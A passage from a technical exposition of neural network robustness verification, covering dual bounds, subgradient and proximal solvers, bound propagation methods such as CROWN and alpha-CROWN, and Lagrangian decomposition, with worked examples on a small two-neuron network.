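In the last row, by contrast, the linear program removes about 95% of the gap left by the faster method. Salman and colleagues give this little weight because the network already misclassifies 39% of unchanged images. That is a fair point about the network's usefulness, but the result still goes against their general conclusion that exact solutions help little. That conclusion fits the networks trained in other ways much better.

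In a second experiment, they measured the largest ε each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, the mean certified ε was 0.0150 for the method that needs less computation and 0.0189 for the exact linear program, while an attack needed 0.0527. Across the MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way or on attacked images, the attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

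This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. The attack may have missed smaller changes that also work, in which case the relaxation accounts for only part of the gap. The search for ε also had a tolerance of 5% of the value from the method that needs less computation, so smaller differences between the methods would not show up. For one robustly trained network, the reported mean rises from 0.1532 to 0.1608, which is one 5% step.

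### Tightening the intermediate bounds

All of these results assume a given set of intermediate bounds, which determine the size of each triangle. A triangle with limits l and u has area −lu/2, and its greatest height above the ReLU is −lu/(u − l). Halving both limits halves the height and reduces the area to a quarter. If either limit reaches 0, the triangle shrinks to a line and the neuron no longer loosens the bound.

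In the small network, if both neurons have limits of −r and r, the best bound is 1 + r. The correct limits have r = 2, so the bound is 3. Limits of −3 and 3 would give a bound of 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic with the correct limits. When only one input could change, r fell to 1 and the bound of 2 was exact.

Computing dual bounds on inner neurons helps from the second layer on, where interval arithmetic starts to lose information. Suppose a third ReLU receives z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 and supplies the new output. Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, this output is always 0. Interval arithmetic places z₃ between −2.5 and 1.5, and with these limits the best dual bound on the output is 1.125. If the verifier first computes a dual bound on z₃, the earlier bound of 3 on x₁ + x₂ lowers the upper limit on z₃ to 0.5, and the bound on the output falls to 0.5 as well. With a bias of −3, the same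 step would lower the limit to 0 and prove that the unit is always off.

The bound depends on whether the verifier maximises activations or pre-activations. Dvijotham and colleagues state the procedure for activations and then derive the limits on pre-activations by interval arithmetic. In this example, interval arithmetic still gives 1.5 for z₃, because the true range of both x₁ and x₂ is 0 to 2. Maximising the activation ReLU(z₃) gives 1.125, because the unit's own triangle relaxation loosens the result. A second round with the new limit gives 0.93, and further rounds slowly approach 0.5. Maximising the pre-activation, as Salman and colleagues do, gives 0.5 in the first round.

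Their experiments suggest that computing the intermediate bounds with linear programs helps more than solving the final problem exactly. They also tested a version that solves only the final linear program exactly and takes its intermediate bounds from the cheaper method. On an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on attacked images, this version raised the mean certified ε by 6%. Using linear programs for the intermediate bounds as well raised it by 37%. For the small convolutional network with ordinary training, the gains were 9% and 26%.

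Even the best intermediate bounds carry over looseness from earlier layers, so the looseness tends to build up with depth. In networks with 100 neurons per layer, trained on attacked images, the median gap between the certified ε and the attack's ε was 33% of the attack's ε with two hidden layers and 64% with nine. The networks were trained separately and the comparison used only ten images, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

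Ehlers also adds a constraint to the linear program requiring that the rule be broken, before tightening the limits. The new limits then need to hold only for inputs that break the rule. If there are no such inputs, the constraints may eventually contradict each other.

This is enough to prove the 2.5 rule on the small network. Suppose some input gave an output above 2.5. The relaxation requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ a + 2, so a would have to be more than 0.5. Since b is at least −1, both pre-activations would then be above −0.5. With limits of −0.5 and 2, the upper side of each triangle becomes x ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and therefore

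x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.6a + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts the assumption, so no such input exists. The program never uses a constraint that couples the two neurons, and repeating the step would prove any limit above 2. This is consistent with the earlier result that no multipliers give a bound below 3, because that result assumed the limits −2 and 2. In the Lagrangian method, the violated rule would become one more constraint with its own multiplier. Dvijotham and colleagues do not include this constraint when they tighten their bounds.

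### Exact answers for one smooth hidden layer

The convex-hull principle identifies the best dual bound, but it doesn't determine in advance how far this bound is from the true worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues give two guarantees of closeness to the true worst case for a special case, using algorithms other than the dual bound. In this case, the network has one hidden layer and a linear output, the derivative of its activation function changes at a bounded rate, and the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x̂.

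The first guarantee applies to small balls. Let G be the length of the objective's gradient at x̂, and let K be a limit, computed from the weights, on how fast the gradient can change. The algorithm evaluates the gradient at its current point, moves to the point at distance ε from x̂ in the gradient's direction, and repeats. If ε is below G/(2K), the gradient can't turn far enough within the ball to create a local maximum other than the global one, and the algorithm converges to the global maximum. Each step multiplies the guaranteed bound on the error by εK/(G − εK).

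For the small network with sigmoids and x̂ = (0, 0), G is 0.5 and K is about 0.19, so the guarantee holds for any radius below about 1.3. The first step reaches the maximum at a = ε and b = 0.

For larger balls, they replace the objective by its second-order Taylor approximation. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is a trust-region problem, which has an efficient exact solution even when the function is not concave. If the third derivative of the activation function is bounded, the result differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where κ depends on the weights. In the same example with ε = 1, the approximation gives 1.5 and the true maximum is 1.462, well within the guaranteed error of 0.118. (The printed formula for κ should use the absolute values of the output weights, and the limit on the trace in the printed semidefinite program should be ε² instead of ε.)

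Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are too strong for most practical problems. Neither guarantee covers ReLU networks, the most common kind, because the derivative of a ReLU jumps at 0. Both guarantees are also limited to networks with one hidden layer. Large weights make K large, which can shrink the permitted radius to almost zero. The error term of the second guarantee grows with the cube of ε.

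## How are good multipliers found?

The single-neuron relaxation determines the best bound that multipliers can give, but a verifier still has to find multipliers that come close to that bound. The dual bound is convex in the multipliers, but it has no gradient at its kinks, such as the point of the V in the small network. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore propose a subgradient method, though they give no step-size rule or rate of convergence.

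### The violations give the direction

Write m for all the multipliers together. For a given m, the verifier solves the separate problems and obtains solutions x* and z*. These usually violate the linking constraints, by

zˡ* − Wˡxˡ* − bˡ for the constraint with multiplier μˡ, and

xˡ⁺¹* − hˡ(zˡ*) for the constraint with multiplier λˡ.

Let v be the list of all these violations. With x* and z* held fixed, the Lagrangian is an affine function of the multipliers, and its slopes are the entries of v. At other multipliers m′, its value is therefore g(m) + vᵀ(m′ − m). The bound g(m′) is a maximum over all candidates, including this one, so

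g(m′) ≥ g(m) + vᵀ(m′ − m) for every m′.

A vector v with this property is called a subgradient. Any multipliers with a lower bound than g(m) must make vᵀ(m′ − m) negative, so the method moves against v:

m ← m − ηv, with step size η > 0.

For instance, if a neuron's z* is above Wx* + b, the update lowers its μ, which discourages a large z in the next round.

The verifier gets x* and z* as a by-product of computing the bound. Each step mainly involves multiplying once by each weight matrix and once by its transpose, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards once. De Palma and colleagues use the same kind of operations in their solvers, which lets them exploit the structure of convolutions and compute hundreds of bounds at once on a GPU.

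### One step on the small network

In the small network, λ = (−1, −1) is fixed and only μ₁ and μ₂ can change. At μ = (0, 0), both neuron problems have their maximum at z = 2. The input problem is to maximise 0, so every input is a solution, and the first step depends on which input the program returns.

If it returns a = b = 0, then Wx = (0, 0) and the violations are (2, 2). A step of ¼ leads to μ = (−½, −½), where the bound has its minimum of 3. If it returns a = b = 1, then Wx = (2, 0), which already agrees with z₁ = 2. The violations are (0, 2), the step leads to μ = (0, −½), and the bound is

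2 + 1 + 1 = 4,

the same as before.

When both multipliers are between −½ and 0, the bound is 4 minus twice the smaller of |μ₁| and |μ₂|. It stays at 4 until both multipliers are nonzero, because the improvement comes from b cancelling between the two neurons. Even so, the second version of the step reduced the distance to the best multipliers from 0.71 to 0.5.

A step can also make the bound worse. At μ = (0, −½), the second neuron's problem has two solutions, z₂ = 2 and z₂ = −2, and the input problem returns a = 1, b = −1. With z₂ = 2 the next step reaches the minimum, but with z₂ = −2 it leads to μ = (−½, ½) and a bound of 5. The verifier therefore keeps the best bound so far.

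Starting with every free multiplier at 0 creates many more ties in a deep network. The objective is then 0 in every subproblem except those for the last layer's neurons, so nearly all of the first step depends on how the program breaks ties.

### Step sizes and convergence

With a fixed step size, the search may never settle, even after it has found the minimum. With steps of ¼ on the small network, and b = 0 whenever b makes no difference, the search can repeat three points forever:

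| μ₁ = μ₂ | Bound | Each z* | Each entry of Wx* | Violation | Next μ₁ = μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −½ |
| −½ | 3 | 2 (tied with −2) | 1 | 1 | −¾ |
| −¾ | 4.5 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The violation is 1 even at the minimum, so the program can't use its size to decide when to stop. The average of the solutions is more useful. Over one cycle, z* and Wx* both average ⅔, so the linear constraints hold exactly, and each activation averages 4/3. This average is a solution of the single-neuron relaxation with an output of 8/3, or about 2.67. No multipliers can therefore give a bound below 8/3, so more searching will not prove the 2.5 rule.

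To guarantee convergence, the steps must shrink towards 0, but slowly enough that their sum is unlimited. A step size proportional to 1/√t at step t satisfies both conditions. The proof follows the distance to the best multipliers m*. Expanding the square and applying the subgradient inequality gives

‖m_new − m*‖² ≤ ‖m − m*‖² − 2η(g(m) − g(m*)) + η²‖v‖².

A small enough step therefore always brings the multipliers closer to m*, even if the bound rises. Let R be the starting distance and G a limit on the length of v. Adding up the inequality over T steps shows that the best bound found exceeds the minimum by at most

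(R² + G² Ση²) / (2 Ση).

With the best fixed step size for a given T, this bound is RG/√T, so reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps. For the small network, R² is ½ and G² is 20, so the formula gives 1,000 steps to guarantee an error of 0.1. The search may need only one step, so the guarantee is very pessimistic here.

Polyak's rule sets the step size η to the gap between the current bound and a target value, divided by ‖v‖². The natural target for a verifier is 0, since a violation bound of 0 proves the rule being checked. For the 3.5 rule, the violation bound starts at 0.5. If the input problem returns a = b = 0, the first step size is 0.5/8 = 1/16, which gives μ = (−⅛, −⅛) and a bound of 0.25. The second is 0.25/2 = ⅛, which gives μ = (−¼, −¼) and a bound of 0. For the 2.5 rule, no multipliers reach the target, so the steps don't shrink to 0 and the search may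 not converge.

### Adam and automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation, which frameworks such as PyTorch use to train networks, can compute the violations from the dual bound, so a programmer doesn't have to code them by hand. The bound consists of matrix products, sums and maxima, and the derivative of a maximum is the derivative of the term that attains it, provided no other term ties with it.

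At a tie, the derivative PyTorch computes depends on how the code expresses the maximum. PyTorch takes the derivative of |v| at 0 to be 0, so writing the small network's input problem with absolute values selects the middle of the box, a = b = 0, and gives the good first step. Other ways of writing the same maximum can produce a vector that is not a subgradient. The search then moves in a poor direction, but the next bound is still valid.

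The formulas for sigmoid and tanh units contain a square root whose derivative is infinite when the two stationary points merge, and multiplying it by a slope of 0 gives an undefined result. The program can avoid this by treating the stationary point as a constant during differentiation, which gives the same derivative because the slope of q is 0 there.

Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, can replace the plain update. It keeps running averages of each component of v and of its square, and uses them to scale the step separately for each multiplier. This helps when violations differ greatly in size from layer to layer. It doesn't remove the problem with ties. With a step size of ¼, Adam's first step on the small network gives a bound of 3.5 if the violations are (2, 2), but leaves it at 4 if they are (0, 2). Adam also fails to converge on some convex problems, so the guarantee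 above doesn't apply to it.

*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) presents the verification dual as one example of this style of optimisation, but gives no numerical results for it. Tao, Tong and Tan also run Adam for up to 3,000 steps on the dual of a least-squares problem. The multipliers of that problem have to satisfy an equation, and the program satisfies it only approximately, so stopping early does not give a valid bound. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has no such equation, so it is better suited to this method.

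### Setting every multiplier in one backward pass

Bound propagation, which passes linear upper and lower bounds backwards through the network, is much quicker because it does not search. Salman and colleagues show that the method amounts to choosing particular multipliers.

Suppose that on a neuron's interval the function lies below the line āz + b̄ and above the line a̲z + b̲. If λ is negative, the per-neuron problem needs an upper limit on h, and

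μz − λh(z) ≤ (μ − λā)z − λb̄.

Choosing μ = λā removes z, and the neuron contributes at most −λb̄. If λ is positive, the same argument with the lower line gives μ = λa̲ and a contribution of at most −λb̲. The remaining terms are those for the hidden activations, which vanish if λˡ⁻¹ = (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ. Starting from λᴸ⁻¹ = −c, the pass alternates between two operations:

- multiply each λ by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on its sign, to get μ,
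- multiply μ by the transposed weight matrix to get the λ of the layer before.

Bound propagation closely resembles ordinary backpropagation, except that it uses the slope of a bounding line where backpropagation uses the derivative of h. Tao and colleagues explain that backpropagation also computes Lagrange multipliers, by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian with respect to each intermediate variable to 0, one variable at a time.

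In the small network, λ is −1 and the upper side of each triangle has slope ½, so a single pass gives μ = (−½, −½), the best multipliers.

Wong and Kolter derived their version in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). The adversarial polytope is the set of all outputs that the allowed inputs can produce, and the method encloses it in a convex set. They started from the dual of Ehlers's linear program and used the slope u/(u − l) for both lines of an ambiguous ReLU. The lower line then passes through the origin, and the neuron contributes max(μl, 0).

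Wong and colleagues turned this into a set of building blocks. Their dual layer for an operation combines the upper limit on its conjugate with a rule for passing multipliers backwards. For a linear operation, the rule is to multiply by the transposed weights, and the limit is exact. A skip connection runs in the opposite direction in the dual, and multipliers arriving by different routes are added together. A program can therefore assemble the dual of a complicated network one operation at a time.

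CROWN allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. For an ambiguous ReLU, αz is a valid lower line for any α between 0 and 1. A common rule, also used by DeepPoly, is to choose the α that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. This α is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if u is smaller.

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that the backward pass gives the exact optimum of the linear program built from a fixed set of lines, provided the verifier uses the same lines when it computes the bounds for different neurons. This is because each substitution in the pass puts an activation on its upper or lower line, and no other constraint in the program prevents all the activations from being on those lines at once. If the verifier uses different lines for different neurons' bounds, the linear program and CROWN can give different results. Even when it uses the same lines throughout,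 another set of lines may give a better bound.

The multipliers from a backward pass are a natural starting point for the subgradient method. For a ReLU network, the dual bound at these multipliers equals the propagated bound. For other functions it may be lower, because the verifier solves each neuron's problem exactly instead of relying on the lines. De Palma and colleagues start the search in their own dual from any bound-propagation method. Starting this way also avoids the many ties that occur when all multipliers are 0, but it doesn't guarantee a lower initial bound. For example, to prove that the output of the small network is never negative, a verifier maximises −x₁ − x₂. With all multipliers at 0 the bound is 0, which is exact, while Wong and Kolter's slopes give 1. Computing both bounds takes little extra time, and the search can start from the multipliers that give the better one.

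### Searching over slopes

No fixed method of choosing the lower slopes is best for every objective. The bounds below are on the violation of two rules that hold on the small network, with the same α for both neurons. The true maximum violation is 0 for both rules.

| Rule | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is at least 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The output is at least a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

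The second rule needs a skip connection that carries *a* to the objective. Wong and Kolter's slope is ½, which is exact only for the second rule. A method that always picks a slope of 0 or 1 cannot prove the second rule, even if it picks different slopes for the two neurons.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the main reason: a poor slope in one layer loosens the bounds in the layers that follow, and the errors compound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the procedure. Interval arithmetic supplies the first limits on each layer. The program then propagates the lines, computes new limits from them, and changes each slope in the direction that tightens the output bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearest end. T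 such updates take T full backward passes, and DeepPoly is the case T = 0. For the second rule in the table, a single step of ½ from α = 0 reaches the exact bound.

α-CROWN searches along μ = αλ for ambiguous ReLUs with positive λ, keeps μ = λu/(u − l) for those with negative λ, and always sets λˡ⁻¹ = (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ. This covers only some of the possible multipliers, but the best slopes α give the same bound as the best multipliers if the intermediate bounds are fixed and no tighter than the relaxation already implies. The upper side of a triangle meets the two lower sides only at the ends of the interval, so a neuron inside its interval never needs multipliers on both the upper side and a lower side. Tighter limits from elsewhere can break this equality, because general multipliers can use them directly, while the slopes benefit only through the shape of the triangle.

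*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, also from 2026, writes α-CROWN as a recursion. The bound for an objective on one layer is the best bound, over all slopes, for a new objective on the previous layer. The slopes of successive layers therefore multiply each other, and the search is in general not convex. Dvijotham and colleagues objected to Wong and Kolter's unconstrained form of the dual for this reason. Non-convexity matters only if the verifier optimises the slopes, and even then every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound. The search also has at most one variable per ambiguous neuron, while the Lagrangian method has two multipliers for most neurons. If the search also updates the intermediate bounds, it can go below the best dual bound for the original limits.

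The same idea works for other operations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, notes that any weighted average of the two lower McCormick planes of a product is a valid lower bound, and that averaging the two upper planes in the same way gives a valid upper bound. The weight can then be a variable in the search, like α.

### Multipliers from a trained network

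A verifier that handles thousands of similar inputs solves nearly the same problem each time. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham and colleagues train a second network to predict the multipliers. This verifier network takes the activations of the first network, the predictor, and the correct label, and outputs every multiplier in one forward pass, which replaces the search.

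They argue that a neural network could not predict multipliers that had to satisfy constraints or be exactly optimal, since its output is only approximate. The argument holds for constraints that are equations between multipliers, but not for the slopes in α-CROWN, which only have to lie between 0 and 1. A network whose last layer is a sigmoid always outputs numbers in that range, so it could predict these slopes.

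The two networks train together. For each batch of examples, the program computes a loss and takes one gradient step on each network. The step on the verifier network improves its multipliers, while the step on the predictor changes the weights so that it fits the data and is easier to verify. With a weighting κ between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − κ) × (ordinary training loss) + κ log(1 + g).

The second term, as printed, is undefined when the bound g is −1 or lower, and training aims to make g negative. Replacing the term with log(1 + eᵍ) would avoid the problem.

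The bound can serve as a loss because it also has derivatives with respect to the weights. If the intermediate bounds are held fixed, the derivatives are −μˡ(xˡ*)ᵀ for the weight matrix Wˡ and −μˡ for the biases. Automatic differentiation can add the effect of the weights on the intermediate bounds. The 2018 verification paper mentioned this possibility but left it for later work.

Wong and Kolter had used their own bound for training before that. Dvijotham and colleagues write that this requires solving an optimisation problem for every example, but Wong and colleagues write that the method bounds the linear program with a backward pass and never solves it. The intermediate bounds take more computation, since every hidden neuron needs its own, and in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Wong and colleagues reduce this to linear growth by estimating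 the required sums of absolute values with random projections. The estimates are good enough for training, but a proof requires the exact sums.

### Pairs of runs

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within ε of each other give outputs that differ by at most δ. It uses two copies of the network and adds a third set of variables for the differences between corresponding neurons. These variables have their own linking constraints, Δz = WΔx, in which the biases cancel.

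The small network shows why the extra variables help. When ε is 0.1, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.2. If a verifier ties the inputs together but relaxes each copy separately, its best dual bound is 2.1, because one copy can use the upper sides of its triangles while the other uses the lower sides. But the difference between two ReLU outputs always lies between 0 and the difference between their pre-activations. Each Δz is between −0.2 and 0.2, so Δx is at most Δz/2 + 0.1. With multipliers of −½ on the two equations for Δz, the bound falls to 0.3.

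Fukuda and colleagues set the multipliers in their dual in one backward pass rather than searching for them. The pass starts with a non-zero multiplier only on the output difference. A linear program computes the actual bounds. The dual has a separate term for each neuron, so it gives a quick estimate of how much the bound would improve if branch and bound split on the sign of a particular difference. The method splits on the difference with the best estimate. A poor estimate may lead to a less useful split, but it cannot make the verifier unsound. The method remains incomplete because the sign of a difference does not determine which ReLUs are on.

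## What other ways are there to split the network?

The multipliers μ and λ separate every linear step of the network from the activation step that follows it. A verifier can instead group several equations, enforce them exactly, and put multipliers only on the links between groups. Larger groups need fewer multipliers and can give tighter bounds, but the problem for each group may be harder to solve.

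### Two copies of each pre-activation

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* and its extended version by De Palma and colleagues group each activation step with the linear step after it. The first linear step has no activation before it, so it forms a group with the input set S. Neighbouring groups then share only the pre-activations, which one group produces and the next group uses. The method gives each group its own copy. Write pˡ for the copy that the linear step produces and zˡ for the copy that the activation function receives. The groups are

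- x⁰ in S, with p⁰ = W⁰x⁰ + b⁰,
- xˡ = hˡ⁻¹(zˡ⁻¹), with pˡ = Wˡxˡ + bˡ, for l = 1, …, L − 1,
- zᴸ⁻¹, which determines the output.

The only constraints between groups are zˡ = pˡ, and each of these receives a vector of multipliers μˡ. The Lagrangian is

cᵀhᴸ⁻¹(zᴸ⁻¹) + d + Σ (μˡ)ᵀ(zˡ − pˡ), summed over l = 0, …, L − 1.

The two copies are equal in any real run of the network, so weak duality holds as before, and every choice of μ gives an upper bound on the worst violation. This technique is called Lagrangian decomposition, or variable splitting.

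In a middle group, the terms are (μˡ⁻¹)ᵀzˡ⁻¹ − (μˡ)ᵀ(Wˡxˡ + bˡ). The weights Wˡ act only on the activations, after the nonlinear function, so they don't tie the neurons of the group together. Each neuron has its own problem,

maximise μz − νx, where x = h(z),

and ν is the neuron's entry in the vector (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ. In the last group, ν is the neuron's entry in −c.

Both papers let the point (z, x) range over the convex hull of the neuron's graph. This doesn't change the maximum, because the objective is linear in z and x. For an ambiguous ReLU, the hull is a triangle, and a linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner:

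| Corner (z, x) | Value of μz − νx |
|---|---|
| (l, 0) | μl |
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (u, u) | (μ − ν)u |

The largest of these is the original method's ReLU formula with λ replaced by ν. The same substitution works for ReLUs that are always on or always off.

For the sigmoid, the 2020 paper first constructs the hull. It uses Newton's method or a binary search to find the point where the straight part of the upper side meets the curve. This point depends only on the lower limit l, so a program can store the results in a table. The bound doesn't require this step, because the per-neuron formula for the sigmoid already gives the maximum over the hull.

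The input problem is also the same as before, but both papers misprint its solution for a Euclidean ball. The best change to the input is in the direction of −(W⁰)ᵀμ⁰ (or the opposite direction when minimising), but the printed formulas omit the weights. For the small network with a unit ball and μ = (−½, −½), omitting them would give an input value of about 0.71 instead of 1, which is too low for a valid bound.

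### Why the bound is never looser

The decomposition has one multiplier per neuron where the original method has two, so the aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs need about 300 multipliers instead of 600. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the decomposition's bound is at least as tight as the original bound with the same μ and any λ.

To see why, compare what the two methods compute for one hidden neuron. The original method solves two separate problems, one for the pre-activation and one for the activation:

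max over z of (μz − λh(z)) + max over x of (λ − ν)x.

The decomposition solves a single problem, whose objective is the sum of the same two terms with x = h(z):

max over z of [(μz − λh(z)) + (λ − ν)h(z)] = max over z of (μz − νh(z)).

The maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima. Since h(z) always lies within the limits on x, the single problem can't give a larger value. If λ = ν, the second term disappears and the two values are equal. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ReLU, so the result also holds for sigmoid and tanh units with the usual limits h(l) and h(u).

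On the small network, the comparison needs the version with a separate output layer, y = x₁ + x₂, and a multiplier of −1 on its equation. Then ν is −1 for both neurons. With μ = (−½, −½), the original method gives these bounds:

| λ₁ = λ₂ | Two neurons | Activations | Input | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| −¾ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −1¼ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
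| −1½ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The decomposition always gives 3 for this μ because it sets λ to −1. With λ = −½, the neuron problem has its maximum at z = −2, where the activation is 0, while the activation problem has its solution at x = 2. The decomposition doesn't allow the two activation values to differ.

Changing λ doesn't always loosen the bound. With μ = (−¼, −¼), both λ = (−½, −½) and λ = (−1, −1) give 3.5. Here z = 2 is optimal for the neuron problem, and it produces the activation that is optimal for the other problem.

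Both methods have the same best bound. If we start with the best multipliers for the original method, keep μ and replace λ by ν, the bound can't rise, and it can't fall because it was already the minimum. De Palma and colleagues use linear programming duality to reach the same conclusion for ReLU networks. They describe the decomposition as a search over a subset of the original multipliers that always contains an optimum.

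The resulting function of μ is the same as the dual that Salman and colleagues obtained by leaving the hidden activations unlimited. Their bound was finite only when λ = ν. In the decomposition, the program computes ν from the next layer's μ, so every μ is allowed and the function stays convex. Unlike the multipliers in α-CROWN, which depend on the slopes in all the later layers, each ν depends only on the next layer, so a program can handle all the layers at the same time.

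A program that uses the original method can apply the theorem without changing its search. After the last step, it keeps μ, recomputes λ as ν and evaluates the bound once more. The plain subgradient method also works directly on the new dual, with the disagreement zˡ − pˡ as the subgradient.

### Which equations belong together

The papers group an activation with the linear step after it because this keeps the problems easy to solve. Grouping it with the linear step before it would give a tighter bound but make the problems much harder. Each group would then contain a whole hidden layer, x′ = ReLU(Wx + b), with the incoming x in a box. On the small network, one group would contain the entire problem, so solving it exactly would give the true maximum of 2. But in general, maximising a linear function over such a group is as hard as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard.

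There is an option between these two. Each neuron can have its own copy of all its inputs, with multipliers that penalise differences between the copies. In the small network, the first neuron receives (a₁, b₁) and the second (a₂, b₂). A multiplier of −1 on b₁ − b₂ gives the two problems

maximise ReLU(a₁ + b₁) − b₁ and maximise ReLU(a₂ − b₂) + b₂.

The first objective equals the larger of a₁ and −b₁, and the second equals the larger of a₂ and b₂. Both are at most 1, so the bound is 2. This bound is exact and proves the 2.5 rule. The earlier limit of 3 doesn't apply because each neuron's problem now includes a and b separately, not only their sum or difference.

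This tighter split needs many more multipliers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million copied inputs, compared with 1,000 pre-activations. De Palma and colleagues' grouping can't improve on the best single-neuron bound, but it needs only one multiplier per neuron.

### A penalty on disagreement

The subgradient method can oscillate because a small change in μ can move a neuron from one corner of its triangle to another. De Palma and colleagues therefore offer a second solver, based on the proximal method. At each round, it looks for new multipliers m that lower the bound without moving far from the current μ:

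minimise D(m) + ‖m − μ‖²/(2τ).

Here D is the decomposition's dual bound, and τ controls how far the multipliers can move.

To solve this problem, write v for the disagreement z − p. For a fixed candidate z, x and p, the part that depends on m is mᵀv + ‖m − μ‖²/(2τ). Its minimum is at m = μ − τv. Substituting this back leaves

cᵀx + d + μᵀv − (τ/2)‖v‖²,

where x is the last layer's activation. This is called the augmented Lagrangian. It subtracts a penalty for any disagreement, whatever its sign, in addition to the linear term μᵀv. The solver maximises it over all groups together and then sets μ ← μ − τv. This looks like a subgradient step, but v now comes from a problem that already discourages large disagreements.

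The penalty contains products of zˡ and pˡ, which belong to different groups, so the groups are no longer independent. The problem has no closed-form solution, and the solver needs an inner loop.

The quadratic term depends only on z − p, so it stays constant when both copies change by the same amount, and the inner problem's solution need not be unique. De Palma and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the term makes the inner problem strongly convex. (They minimise, so their problem is convex where the one here is concave.) The inner loop doesn't need strong convexity, however.

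### Frank-Wolfe steps

The inner loop uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which maximises a smooth concave function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. At each step, it replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set where that approximation is largest, and moves part of the way towards it. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the set, so it is also in the set.

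The augmented Lagrangian has slope μ − τv with respect to z and −(μ − τv) with respect to p. The dual bound has the same coefficients when its multipliers are m = μ − τv, so the program can reuse its existing solutions to the separate problems, including the three corners of the triangle.

This is also where the convex hull becomes necessary, because an average of two points on the ReLU's graph is usually off the graph but always in the triangle. For smooth units, the program still needs only the curve, since every linear problem has a solution on it and averages of its points stay in the hull.

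The solver updates one group at a time. Suppose a middle group currently has the values z and p, and the linear problem returns ẑ and p̂. Write m for the current value of μ − τv at the layer of z, and m′ for its value at the layer of p. Along the segment from the old values to the new ones, the augmented Lagrangian changes by

γS − γ²Q/2, where

S = mᵀ(ẑ − z) − m′ᵀ(p̂ − p),

Q = τ‖ẑ − z‖² + τ′‖p̂ − p‖².

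Here γ is the fraction of the segment, and τ and τ′ are the penalty weights of the two layers. This is a parabola in γ, so the best step is γ = S/Q, or 1 if S/Q is greater than 1. S is never negative, because the new point maximises the linear approximation. The first group has no z terms. The last group has no p terms, but its S includes the change in the output, cᵀ(x̂ − x).

Updating the groups in turn lets each one use the latest values from its neighbours. This makes each pass sequential, but a GPU can still process all the neurons of a layer together.

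### The solver on the small network

The small network has two groups, one for the input and one for the two neurons. We start with μ = (0, 0) and τ = ¼. Both neurons are at the corner (2, 2), and we assume the input problem returns a = b = 1, the unlucky choice that left the subgradient method's bound at 4.

The produced pre-activations are p = (2, 0), so the disagreement is v = (0, 2) and m is (0, −½). The linear input problem is now to maximise ½(a − b). Its solution is a = 1, b = −1, which gives p̂ = (0, 2). For this group, S is 1 and Q is ¼ × 8 = 2, so γ is ½. The input moves halfway, to a = 1, b = 0, and p becomes (1, 1). The neurons stay at their corner, so v becomes (1, 1) and the multipliers become (−¼, −¼).

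The next rounds need one pass each:

| Round | z₁ = z₂ | p₁ = p₂ | Disagreement | New μ₁ = μ₂ | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −¼ | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −½ | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ | 3 |

In the third round, m starts at (−¾, −¾), and solving the linear problem gives the corner (−2, 0) for both neurons. S is 2 and Q is 8, so they move only a quarter of the way toward it, to z = 1 and x = 1.5. The copies now agree, and μ stops changing. With the same step size, the subgradient method could cycle.

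The final values are also the optimum of the single-neuron relaxation. In their branch-and-bound verifier, De Palma and colleagues run the last input from the inner loop through the real network to look for counterexamples.

On larger networks, one pass rarely solves the inner problem exactly, and the solver moves on after a fixed number of passes. An unfinished maximisation can return a value that is too low, so the augmented Lagrangian is not a safe bound. The program instead gets its bound by evaluating D(μ), solving each separate problem exactly. The method can therefore stop at any time and still give a safe bound, like the subgradient method.

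The closed formula removes only the inner step size. The user still has to choose τ for every layer. A small τ makes the inner problem easier but allows only small changes in the multipliers. De Palma and colleagues reduce τ as the search proceeds. They also add momentum, a running total of past updates:

π ← βπ + τv, then μ ← μ − π,

with β between 0 and 1. With β = 0, this is the original update.

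### Replacing the inner loop by projections

*DeepSplit* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2021) avoids the inner loop by splitting the network more finely. It uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which also penalises disagreement but updates only half of the variables at a time. (An unrelated tool has the same name: Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, describe a complete verifier based on symbolic intervals, where splitting means dividing the problem into cases.)

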